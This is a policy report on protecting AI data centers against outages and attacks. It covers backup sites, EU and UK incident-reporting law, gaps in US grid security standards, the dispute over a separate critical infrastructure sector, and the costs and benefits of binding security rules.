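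A second site protects against nearly any loss at the first. The American Security Project describes full duplication, in which the backup has its own power, cooling and AI hardware, but says only about 1% of data center capacity is available. Few developers would leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle anyway. For inference, they can instead spread the work across sites that each keep some capacity spare. Two equal sites can each run only half full if either is to take over the other's work, but five can each run 80% full and still cover the loss of one. For training, copies of the checkpoints at a second site save the work already done but don't provide chips to continue it.

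### European and British law

The European Union's NIS2 directive requires providers of data center and cloud services to manage cybersecurity risks, including supply-chain risks and risks to business continuity. Providers must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Member countries must set the maximum fine for the most important companies to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

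More detailed EU rules from 2024 require these providers to protect their systems against failures of supporting utilities, such as electricity and cooling. NIS2 itself requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and leaves much of the choice to the company and its regulator. It doesn't name real-time monitoring that extends to field-level devices, although Data Center Post says the directive requires it.

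NIS2's definition of a data center service is not meant to cover data centers that a company owns and runs only for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own building and sells no cloud services from it might therefore fall outside the data center provisions, although other parts of the directive could still apply.

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This made it easier for the government to help during an incident, but it didn't impose security duties on operators. Those duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill covers data centers with a capacity of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for its own use, so it would include any large AI training site. It sets a 24-hour deadline for a first incident report and a maximum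 penalty of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many of the detailed duties depend on secondary legislation.

### Where American rules stop

In the United States, the strictest rules for control systems are the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards set by NERC, the grid reliability body. They bind the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid, and require access controls, staff training, incident reports and recovery plans. Fines for violations can exceed $1 million a day.

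These standards generally don't cover a data center's own equipment, because the data center is the utility's customer. A utility may have to control every remote login to the breaker that feeds a site, but no NERC standard would prevent the site from leaving a factory password on the next breaker downstream. A developer that owns large generators connected to the grid may have to follow the standards for the generators, but not for its chillers. NERC's proposal to register large computing loads could narrow this gap.

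A few other federal rules cover parts of the problem. Cloud companies that serve federal agencies must meet the government's physical security and redundancy requirements. Public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require critical infrastructure companies to report incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA, but in June 2026 the American Security Project still described the requirements as forthcoming. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center.

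Voluntary sharing of threat information is also uncertain. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share this information with the government and each other, but a stopgap measure keeps the protection in place only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035.

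### The dispute over a separate sector

The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead agency, and data centers are not one of them. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, says that a 2024 White House memorandum designated data centers as a critical part of US infrastructure, while the American Security Project says the industry has no designation under the same memorandum. The American Security Project is right that data centers have no sector of their own, but many fall under existing sectors, particularly information technology.

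Supporters of a change disagree about what the new sector should contain. The American Security Project wants it to cover the largest AI data centers. At a House hearing in April 2026, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies suggested combining data centers with cloud providers, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the broadest proposal, which would include AI models, their weights and chips as well as data centers, because no single company can defend against flaws that span several companies (ARI, 2026).

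CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector, as ARI explains. The assets should provide common functions, their disruption should be debilitating, existing arrangements should not manage the risks adequately, and the members should benefit from coordination. AI data centers pass the coordination test fairly easily, since they share suppliers. The disruption test is harder to pass because losing a month of training would mainly hurt one developer, although losing a site that answers requests from hospitals and banks could be debilitating.

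The dispute centers on the third test. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's threat-sharing center, told the April hearing that data centers "are integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions". His group has a special section for data centers. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, said the framework doesn't make clear which agency should understand the risks or lead the response to an attack. Both statements can be true, because an industry can take part in discussions without any agency being in charge.

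Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would bring federal help, often free, including incident response and threat intelligence. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, on these benefits, but he also expected agencies to fight over jurisdiction. Designation would not by itself make operators install protective equipment such as flow switches. The space and cloud industries have asked for the same status.

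CISA may also be too weak to help much. In written testimony published with Visner (2026), Montgomery said that CISA had a 40% vacancy rate in key mission areas and that the president's budget proposed cutting another $707 million from its work. The administration had also suspended the council that gave companies legal protection when they discussed vulnerabilities with the government, and had not yet replaced it.

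Critics of the AI industry have a different objection. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) argues that designation would lead AI companies and law enforcement to exchange more information about US citizens, and cites sources who expect it to be used largely to surveil AI's critics. These sources are unnamed and are making a prediction, but the concern is reasonable because some protesters have attacked data centers while many more have only protested. Congress could limit the shared information to technical evidence of intrusions and tampering, since defenders need nothing more to protect equipment such as chillers.

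### The case for binding rules and the case against

The main economic argument for binding rules is that an attack also harms people who don't own the data center. Suppose a three-day outage has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the owner $18 million and its customers another $40 million. Eliminating that risk is worth $180,000 a year to the owner but $580,000 to the owner and customers combined, so the owner will tend to spend too little. IAPS makes this argument about national security and harm to competitors. No security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. IAPS adds that security costs less when builders include it from the start, which makes the current construction boom a good time to introduce a standard.

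There is some evidence that rules help. Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) reports that regulated sites in the SANS survey had about as many incidents as others but roughly half as many financial losses and safety effects. This doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference, since regulated companies include large utilities that might have spent more on security anyway.

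Cost is probably the weakest objection to stronger defenses for AI data centers. The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps would take an additional $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion in computing, or 0.4%. Its source for the $2 billion is a property firm's guide to data center prices, so the estimate is a rough guess. Even if the cost were ten times as high, it would still be small compared with the investment it protects.

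Delay is a more serious problem. If a standard took five years to write, cooling equipment would have gone through several generations by the time it was finished. A mandatory design review could also hold up construction if too few inspectors understood liquid cooling. IAPS would write the standard in phases, beginning with current best practice, and governments could first apply it to the data centers they buy services from.

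Duplicate reporting is already a problem. A listed company with sites in several countries might have to report one attack on its cooling software to a European authority, a British regulator and American investors, by different deadlines and in different forms, while its staff were still trying to restart the chillers. A single form that all the authorities accepted would remove much of this burden without weakening the rules.

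Rules can also require changes that plants can't make. In November 2026 an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, published 18 recommendations for protecting OT from AI-assisted attacks. John Strand, who owns a security company, called them good advice that the industry had needed 15 or 20 years earlier (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). He said some old systems can't be replaced easily, or even isolated, without serious disruption. This applies less to a new AI campus than to a 30-year-old water plant, but an older data center converted for AI may have the same problem.

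Lee would rather governments focus on incentives for operators to adopt technical and company-level measures. Incentives suit defenses that vary from site to site, such as the choice between a water tank and a backup pump. They work less well for incident reporting, because a company that reports an attack suffers the embarrassment while its competitors get most of the benefit. The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest for reporting.

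A rule for the equipment itself could require a tested result instead of particular products. For example, it might require a hall to keep running, or restart within a set number of hours, after any one controller sends the wrong commands. Operators could meet the rule with whatever design suited them, and it would still make sense when the cooling technology changed. It would need honest tests and inspectors who knew enough to tell a hard test from an easy one.
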